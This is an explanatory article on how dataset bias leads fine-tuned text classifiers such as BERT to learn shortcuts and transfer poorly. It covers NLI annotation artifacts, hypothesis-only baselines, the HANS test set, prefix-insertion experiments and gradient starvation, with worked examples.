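# Spurious Prefix Correlations in Fine-Tuned Classifiers: How Dataset Bias Causes Poor Transfer and How to Test for It

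## What is a spurious correlation, and why does it spoil transfer?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. A small invented case shows how one does harm. Someone collects 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, in order to train a program to tell them apart. The tool that copied the positive reviews from their website usually left a stray marker, "##", at the front of the text, and now and then it did the same to a negative one:

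| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with the marker | 450 | 10 |
| No marker | 50 | 490 |

A program that ignored the rest of each review and answered "positive" if the marker was there and "negative" otherwise would get 940 of the 1,000 right. On reviews from another website, where nothing begins with the marker, it would label every review negative. If half of them were positive, it would score 50%. The program transfers poorly, meaning that its accuracy on data from one source does not carry over to data from another.

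A classifier is a program that takes an input, in this case a text, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned much about language from a large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on labelled examples of one task. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up for BERT, a widely used pretrained model, in which the network turns the whole text into a single list of numbers and one added layer converts that list into a score for each label. A standard formula then rescales the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the right label gets a higher probability.

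Training lowers the loss, which depends only on the probabilities the classifier assigns to the labels, not on why it assigns them. A marker that raises the probability of "positive" on 450 positive reviews therefore lowers the loss just as praise for the acting does, and the marker is far easier to detect. A spurious feature that a trained classifier uses is called a shortcut.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what people want from the classifier. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) notes that models trained on IMDB film reviews tend to rely on the numerical ratings that some reviewers typed into their text. A rating of 9 is decent evidence that the reviewer liked the film. It is a shortcut only because the classifier was supposed to use the sentiment of the prose, which is called the intended feature.

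### Why an ordinary test set misses the fault

People usually test a classifier by shuffling the collected data, holding some back, and measuring accuracy on that portion. In the example, the held-back reviews came through the same copying tool and carry the marker at the same rate, so the marker rule scores about 94% on them too.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, distinguishing pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller.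 All three give correct answers on further pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network has learned. People expect it to use shape because of their own assumptions, not because the training data favoured that rule.

We can only tell the rules apart with pictures in which location and shape don't go together as they did in training. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a classifier is later used on. A shifted test set is one in which the training correlation no longer holds.

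### How crowd workers left cues in inference data

Much of what researchers know about such correlations in text comes from natural language inference (NLI). This is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The two standard English datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 training pairs based on photo captions, and MNLI, with about 393,000 pairs from more varied sources. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

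People who have to write many false sentences soon find shortcuts, and the quickest is to negate the premise. For an SNLI caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction in which she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the patterns left by these habits "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They found negation words in contradictions, vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in entailments, and added purposes or causes in neutral sentences. Length also correlated with the label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The instructions probably caused some of these patterns. For a caption about two dogs in a field, the sample answers shown to SNLI's workers described "animals outdoors"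 for entailment, puppies with a stick to catch for neutral, and pets on a couch for contradiction.

Some cues predict the label almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that 99.7% of SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were labeled "contradiction", and Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found 1,784 training hypotheses with the phrase "nobody is", all of them contradictions. Yet these make up only about 1% of the contradictions in SNLI. Dataset bias means the presence of spurious correlations in a dataset, usually because of how people collected it. In SNLI, the bias consists of many small cues, none of which makes any single example wrong. "Nobody is in a pool" really does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. A person who checks examples one at a time will therefore miss the bias, which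 lies in how often each cue appears with each label.

Researchers measured the bias by hiding the premise from the classifier. An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always giving the most common label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the general procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Every training and test example is cut down to one chosen part of the input, and a new model is trained from scratch and tested on that part alone. For NLI this is called the hypothesis-only baseline, a name that comes from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), who tried it on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label score on six.

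*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) reported that fine-tuned BERT, given only the hypothesis, reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. Always guessing the most common label would give 34.2% and 35.4%. Given both the premise and the hypothesis, BERT reached 90.8% and 84.5%. Other teams scored higher using only the SNLI hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with a much simpler word-counting model, and Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with their own BERT. A hypothesis-only score is therefore best treated as a lower bound on how much the hypothesis reveals about the label.

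Language models, like crowd workers, can introduce such patterns into a dataset. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers then scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sentences, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions.

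A low hypothesis-only score proves less than a high one, because the dataset may still contain cues that involve the premise. Feng and colleagues showed this with an altered SNLI in which they replaced each premise with the name of the correct label and arranged the hypotheses so that each occurred once under every label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can read the label directly. They also found a milder case in the real SNLI, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, though a single noun should tell a reader almost nothing. A hypothesis-only model also cannot detect word overlap between the two sentences, the cue that the later HANS test set targets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of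 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These scores are evidence against simple cues in the hypothesis, but they do not rule out cues that need both sentences.

### The definition in symbols

He and colleagues also gave dataset bias a formal definition. Let *x* be an input and *y* its label. Training examples come from a distribution *P* and test examples from a distribution *Q*, with *p* and *q* for probabilities under each. The input splits into two parts. One, *b*(*x*), holds the biased features, such as the choice of particular words. The other, *g*(*x*), holds what the task is about, such as the meaning of the two sentences. He and colleagues assume that the parts are independent once the label is fixed: among contradictions, say, knowing *b*(*x*) gives no further information about *g*(*x*). The probability of an example then factors as

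*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*g*(*x*) | *y*) · *p*(*y* | *b*(*x*)) · *p*(*b*(*x*)),

where the bar means "given". Between training and test, two of the factors stay put and one moves:

- *p*(*g*(*x*) | *y*) = *q*(*g*(*x*) | *y*): the task features go with the labels as before.
- *p*(*b*(*x*)) = *q*(*b*(*x*)): the biased features are as common as before.
- *p*(*y* | *b*(*x*)) ≠ *q*(*y* | *b*(*x*)): the biased features no longer predict the label in the same way.

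The word "not" has the same meaning in the test data and may appear just as often, but its correlation with the label "contradiction" has changed. For this reason, He and colleagues locate the bias in the relation between feature and label. They warn against deleting the features themselves, since removing "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

In the review example *b*(*x*) is the presence or absence of the marker, and *p*(positive | marker) is 450/460, or about 0.98. Suppose a new version of the copying tool puts the marker on 46% of reviews at random. Then *q*(positive | marker) is 0.5. It follows from the factorisation that the best possible classifier for *P* multiplies two sets of odds, one from the words of the review and one from the marker:

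[*p*(*g*(*x*) | positive) / *p*(*g*(*x*) | negative)] × [*p*(positive | *b*(*x*)) / *p*(negative | *b*(*x*))].

For a marked review the second bracket equals 450/10, or 45. Under *Q* it ought to equal 1. The classifier will therefore call a marked review positive unless its wording favours "negative" by more than 45 to 1. A savage review may still come out right, but a lukewarm one will not. Leaving the marker out has an effect too. In training, an unmarked review was negative by odds of 490 to 50, so on the website without markers the classifier leans towards "negative" by nearly 10 to 1 every time. (Strictly, that website also breaks the second condition, because the marker has become rarer.)

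As long as the data came from *P*, the factor of 45 was correct, and a classifier that did not use the marker would have made more mistakes. More reviews from the same website would only confirm the factor.

This is not the only definition. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also separates core features from spurious ones, but it uses the distribution of features given the label instead of the reverse. The two definitions agree as long as the overall frequencies of labels and features stay the same. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real words, because the word that serves as a cue also has a meaning. The assumption fits a meaningless marker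 much better, which is one reason to run experiments that insert a prefix on purpose.

### Biased data, shortcut use and lost accuracy

A high hypothesis-only score shows that ordinary NLI classifiers could ignore the premise, though people often treat it as proof that they do. The score measures bias in the dataset, so whether a particular trained classifier uses that bias as a shortcut has to be tested separately. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran such a test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that models could label without properly comparing the two sentences, and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) trained on the ordinary SNLI data mostly followed the new premise. Its accuracy averaged 73% over the six kinds of edit, ranging from 90% for contradictions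 turned into entailments to 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments.

That score is higher than a classifier that ignores premises should get, but well below the 91% that the same model scored on the normal test set. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can rely partly on telltale phrases in the hypothesis. Their BERT got 98.2% of SNLI pairs right when those phrases pointed to the correct label, and 71.2% when they pointed to a wrong one. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder in other ways, which Srikanth and Rudinger's edits control for better.

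How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on the new data as well as on the classifier. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, shows this on a popular fake-news corpus in which all the real articles came from one news agency. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Even after Verma removed the tag and the duplicate articles, a simple linear classifier relying on the agency's house style scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. The classifier did almost as well on later articles from the same corpus, because the house style had not changed.

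The best linear model scored 0.99 on the ordinary test set but 0.81 on topics absent from training. Most of this drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles rather than from shortcuts. Fake articles made up 46% of the ordinary test set and only 12% of the new one, and when Verma restored the old proportion, the score recovered to 0.94. Average precision, a measure that ignores such proportions, fell by 5.2 points, which is a better estimate of how much worse the model did on new topics. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 12.9 points of average precision after fine-tuning on the same articles, even though its F1 on held-back articles from the training topics had been 0.9995.

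A classifier can thus rely on a shortcut without a visible drop in accuracy, as long as its data keep coming from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Its predictions were reasonably good for the hospitals that supplied the training data, but worse for other hospitals.

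## How did natural language inference reveal shortcuts in fine-tuned classifiers?

Ordinary NLI test sets contain few examples on which a common cue gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) therefore introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that targets cues that depend on both sentences.

The correct label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" is "entailment". A classifier could reach this label by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the actor and the judge swap places in the premise, "entailment" becomes the wrong label, but the word check still predicts it.

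### Three rules of thumb

McCoy and colleagues defined three heuristics, rules that work often but not always. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a classifier answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, the words must appear in the premise as one unbroken run. Under the constituent heuristic, that run must also be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. The second and third heuristics are each a special case of the one before, so the counts below are nested.

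| Heuristic | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong | MNLI training examples for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
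| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Among MNLI training pairs with full overlap, entailments outnumber the other labels by about 8 to 1. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) recounted these pairs in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and got nearly the same figures, with 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs.

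A counterexample is a training example in which the cue and the true label disagree. The 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they first appear, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get those right by adding a crude rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else. MNLI is so large that even a classifier that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

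### Building the test set

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One template for the subsequence heuristic produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 overall. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

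The three sets do not overlap. No pair in the lexical overlap set also fits the subsequence heuristic, and no pair in the subsequence set fits the constituent heuristic.

Two further controls rule out other explanations for a classifier's answers. First, all the sentences in HANS are plausible. If "The student read the book" were paired with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a classifier could reject the hypothesis because books do not read. To avoid such pairs, McCoy and colleagues started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a sensible subject for every verb and a sensible object for every transitive verb, and they checked their additions by hand. Second, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the pair requires. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer",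 but a classifier trained only on examples where "believed" takes a noun as its object would have had little chance to learn this.

MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though most readers would assume not. When testing a classifier trained on MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Merging the two labels before training gave similar results.

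### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

They tested four classifiers. Three were older networks trained on MNLI alone: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; and SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fourth was a fine-tuned BERT. In the table, the three HANS figures in each cell are for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs.

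| Classifier | MNLI accuracy | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99%, 100%, 97% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98%, 100%, 99% | 1%, 2%, 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96%, 96%, 93% | 2%, 6%, 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95%, 99%, 98% | 16%, 4%, 16% |

Both halves of HANS consist of short, rather stilted sentences about doctors, lawyers and senators, so odd style alone cannot explain a gap of around 80 points or more between them. A single HANS score can hide this gap. BERT's accuracy over the whole dataset works out at about 55%, which looks like guessing, but a guesser would have scored about 50% on each half.

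BERT's few successes were concentrated in certain types of sentence pair. It correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and half of those whose hypothesis repeats a clause that follows a word like "unless". Its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

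McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS to check whether its labels were debatable or the test was just too hard. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%, so the labels are sound. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 participants who failed simple control questions. Such workers had reached 92% on MNLI in earlier research, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the 95 remaining workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs. If they had relied on word overlap, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed pairs, as the classifiers did.

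HANS cannot show how a classifier's prediction would change if the overlap were removed, because every pair in it has full overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* by having GPT-4o rewrite MNLI examples to remove a cue while keeping the correct label. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues they tested and RoBERTa on six, including the overlap cues in both cases. Rewriting a sentence also changes other things, and some edits removed several cues at once, so they treat the measured effects as upper bounds for any single cue.

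### Is the architecture or the data to blame?

A classifier might fail on HANS because its architecture cannot represent the grammar, or because training on MNLI did not require it to use the grammar. There is some evidence for each explanation. SPINN, which has sentence structure built in, did better than DA and ESIM on subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. MNLI must therefore contain at least some signal against the heuristics, and a network like SPINN can use that signal.

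McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors mostly to the training data. Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2019 that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Fine-tuning on a corpus as small as MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. BERT probably had the information it needed to classify the swapped pairs, but nothing in the training data made clear that this information mattered for inference.

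If so, better data should fix the problem. To test this, they retrained all four classifiers on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, none identical to a test pair. The new pairs added only about 8% to MNLI's size, but half were counterexamples, so the odds that a pair with full overlap was an entailment fell from 8:1 to roughly even.

BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on all six parts of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as expected for a network that doesn't represent word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, while DA lost about six points and SPINN about three. McCoy and colleagues did not establish how many counterexamples a classifier needs.

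#### What the retrained classifiers had learned

A classifier could also pass this test by memorising its thirty templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those six. Some of BERT's results follow.

| Withheld pair | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
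| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Unless the senators ran, … → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, … → The banker ran. | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
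| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows look like real progress, but the fourth casts doubt on the third. BERT now labeled clauses after both "unless" and "because" as not entailed, although the premise does entail clauses after "because".

When all the passive examples in the added data were non-entailed, BERT labelled every entailed passive "non-entailment", and when they were all entailed, it labelled every non-entailed passive "entailment". In both cases it seems to have learned to associate passive premises with one label, a new spurious correlation that the researchers had introduced while removing the first.

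McCoy and colleagues also tested the retrained BERT on sentence pairs from outside HANS, which Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues had built from comparisons. In these pairs, the hypothesis has the same words as the premise but swaps who is compared with whom. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long pairs improved less because most HANS sentences are short, which would mean the benefit depends on how closely new sentences resemble the added ones.

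### A hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 BERT figures given so far each come from a single training run, and chance affects any run because the added classification layer starts with random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, varying only that layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

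On MNLI the copies were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. On HANS they diverged:

| Part of HANS (non-entailed pairs) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
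| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The 0% on swapped pairs in the original study was partly bad luck, since the average copy got about a fifth of them right. No copy got above 4% on passives, so that failure was not due to luck. A researcher could not have predicted from the MNLI scores which copies would handle swapped subjects and objects.

McCoy, Min and Linzen think the shape of the loss explains the differences between runs. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and small random differences early in training determine which one a run reaches. Later research fits this account. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues compared the 100 copies in 2022 and found that those relying on overlap and those using word order occupy separate basins, regions of low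 loss with higher loss between them. It is safer to train several copies and report the spread, because a single run's score on a shifted test set can be misleadingly high or low.

### Current models

BERT still did poorly on HANS when Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned it on MNLI again in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. Its accuracy averaged 52% over ten runs, and it answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava also got 52% with BERT before applying any method for reducing bias. Their RoBERTa model reached 74%, which they attributed to its stronger pretraining.

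People can now skip fine-tuning and instead describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, often with a few solved examples. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave five models eight examples from SNLI and tested them on HANS. GPT-4o scored 88%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 87%, Phi-4 81%, a small DeepSeek-R1 model 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73%. GPT-4o scored 91% on SNLI, so it lost three points on HANS, whereas BERT typically loses about thirty between MNLI and HANS. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o still scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt.

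Accuracy on HANS depends a good deal on model size. Google's small Gemma 3 1B model scored 52% with a few examples in its prompt, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, along with three Mistral models. All did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and the larger models did best.

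HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences might have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves and found little or no HANS text. Outsiders cannot run the same check on GPT-4o because they cannot search its training data.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have appeared since, so 88% is not an upper limit. There are also harder tests of this kind. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) uses sentences with clauses nested inside one another, some describing likely events and some unlikely ones. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both. At the sixth level of complexity, Claude without step-by-step reasoning answered 81% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 43% for implausible ones, which suggests that it was often guessing from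 what usually happens. Reasoning added about 14 points for plausible sentences and 49 for implausible ones, nearly closing the gap. On the hard questions, accuracy was only around 60% even with reasoning. For Gemini and DeepSeek, by contrast, reasoning helped more on the plausible sentences.

A prompted model has not been trained to reproduce MNLI's labels, so MNLI's correlations have had much less chance to shape its answers. Fine-tuning still carries this risk, as Zhang and Pavlick showed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as an MNLI classifier, then trained it further on machine-written examples selected so that every entailment had full word overlap and no other example did. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs of HANS dropped towards zero. Ordinary machine-written examples did not consistently have this effect. Full overlap was about twice as common in them as in MNLI, but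 its correlation with entailment was only slightly stronger.

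## How does an inserted prefix come to stand for the label?

Word overlap is hard to study experimentally because changing the overlap between two sentences usually changes their meaning too. A prefix (a word, symbol or sentence inserted at the start of a text) avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the content. The experimenter also decides how often the prefix agrees with the label, and can therefore calculate how much a learner gains by using it.

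### The value of a prefix

Suppose a task has *K* equally common labels, each with its own prefix. With probability *c*, a script gives a training example the prefix that names its true label. Otherwise it draws one of the *K* prefixes at random. He et al., who used this design for natural language inference, call *c* the cheating rate.

Take a prefix that names label *t*. If *t* is the true label, the script may insert this prefix on purpose or draw it by luck, so its probability is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*. If the true label is a different one, only luck can produce it, and its probability is (1 − *c*)/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the prefix favours *t* over any other label:

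(*cK* + 1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The natural logarithm of this ratio is the prefix's contribution to the log-odds, measured in nats. Logarithms are convenient here because independent pieces of evidence multiply as ratios but add as log-odds. With three labels, as in NLI, the values are:

| Cheating rate | Share of prefixes that name the true label | Ratio | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
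| 0.3 | 53% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 28 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 99.3% | 298 | 5.7 |
| 1.0 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

Multiplying this ratio by the evidence from the text assumes that the prefix and the text are independent given the label. This holds because the script inserts the prefix based only on the label.

Suppose that without the prefix, a sentence pair is 60% likely to be contradiction, 30% neutral and 10% entailment, and that the prefix names entailment. At a cheating rate of 0.6, the prefix raises the probability of entailment to 38%, still slightly below contradiction at 41%, with neutral at 21%. At a rate of 0.9, entailment becomes 76% likely.

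As with the marker on the film reviews, using the prefix is the best policy on the training distribution, because about three quarters of the examples with this kind of text and prefix are entailments. If the prefixes become random at test time, the same text is again a contradiction 60% of the time, but the learner still predicts "entailment". Even an ideal learner with unlimited data therefore makes errors after the shift wherever the text favours the true label by less than the prefix favours a wrong one. To outweigh a wrong prefix at a cheating rate of 0.9, the text has to make the true label more than 28 times as likely as the label the prefix names, which is a probability of about 97% if only those two labels are plausible.

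*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two labels, the log-odds from features that are independent given the label add up, after a correction to avoid counting the label's base rate twice. In its small synthetic experiment, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every dataset, while an unstable one matched it 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network scored 9.9% on the test set, though the stable feature alone would have given it 75%. If the two training sets were equally large, the odds that a feature matched the label in the pooled data were about 4.7 to 1 for the unstable feature and 3 to 1 for the stable one, so the best policy in training was to follow the unstable feature whenever the two disagreed.

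Real networks don't have to add evidence this neatly, but at least one came close. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examines a model trained on bird pictures in which the background correlated with the type of bird. The model's score for a whole picture (before conversion to a probability) was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

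### Why training picks up the prefix early

In most SNLI pairs, a careful reader can tell the label from the sentences and would gain little from a prefix. This makes the argument from optimality much weaker, yet classifiers still learn to use the prefix. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why this happens even when the intended feature fully determines the label and a simple linear rule could use it. They attributed it partly to how training proceeds.

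Gradient descent adjusts every weight a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average loss. A prefix is the same token each time, so every example that contains it pushes on the same weights. The evidence in the text comes in many wordings. One contradiction depends on "asleep" against "running", another on the number of dogs, and each wording pushes on its own weights in only the few examples where it occurs. (Pretraining narrows this difference, because a pretrained model already treats similar wordings alike.)

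The following invented case extends one that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed. There are two labels, and the prefix names the true one in 90% of the examples, which corresponds to a cheating rate of 0.8. Every example also contains one of five equally common wordings, and the wording is always right. Text alone therefore settles every case. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature and converts the sum into a probability. Since the five wordings behave identically, there are just two numbers to follow: *w*, the weight of each wording, and *v*, the weight of the prefix. The probability of the correct label is

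1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)),

where *m* is *w* + *v* if the prefix is right and *w* − *v* if it is wrong. Each example pushes its weights by one minus that probability, so examples the classifier already gets right with confidence push very little.

Both weights start at zero, so every example has a predicted probability of 0.5 and an error of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes the prefix's weight by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. Each wording occurs in a fifth of the examples, so its weight changes by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The prefix's weight grows four times as much as any wording's, although the prefix is the less reliable feature.

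At the second step the pushes are 0.38 where the prefix is right and 0.57 where it is wrong. The prefix gains another 0.28 and each wording 0.08. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Steps | Wording weight *w* | Prefix weight *v* | Probability of correct label, prefix right | Probability of correct label, prefix wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 62% | 43% |
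| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 70% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 76% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 88% | 29% |
| 48 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 95% | 51% |

For the first ten steps, training makes the classifier worse on the counterexamples. It starts classifying them correctly only after about 48 steps, long after it has learned to classify the other 90% of examples correctly.

If training never stopped, *w* would keep growing while *v* sank towards 1.1, so the prefix's relative influence would shrink. But *w* grows only logarithmically. Nagarajan and colleagues proved, for a broad class of such tasks, that the relative influence of the spurious feature fades only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, and fades more slowly the stronger the correlation. At that rate, halving the influence requires squaring the training time, but fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data.

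Researchers tested this effect in neural networks by building an image dataset in which every picture appeared once with a matching cue and once with a mismatching one. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatching ones ten to one. Networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the cue, even though the duplicates added no new information about the task.

They also describe a second mechanism, which more training doesn't fix. Fitting many varied examples by their content requires larger weights than fitting a few. A classifier can keep its weights small by relying on the cue for most examples and learning just enough content to handle the counterexamples. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards solutions with small weights, and so towards this compromise. The five-wordings example avoids the problem only because every wording occurs with both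 prefixes. In a real dataset, many rare wordings would never occur with a mismatched prefix.

### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, the prefix also slowed learning from the text. With a random prefix, each wording would have reached a weight of 0.81 after ten steps instead of 0.56. The correlated prefix had already raised the probability of the correct label on most examples, so those examples caused smaller updates to the weights of their other features.

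Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a simplified network and two features that occur only in one class, so either feature is enough to identify the label. One occurs in every example of the class and the other in a fraction λ of them. They showed that, by the time training stops, the log-odds the network has learned for the rarer feature are at most λ times those for the common one. If λ is 0.1 and the network assigns 99.99% probability to the correct label for examples with the common feature, it assigns at most 72% for an example that has only the rare one. If λ is 0.01, the limit is 52%, which is close to chance. A single phrase that indicates the label in an NLI dataset may well be that rare, whereas an inserted prefix is present in every example.

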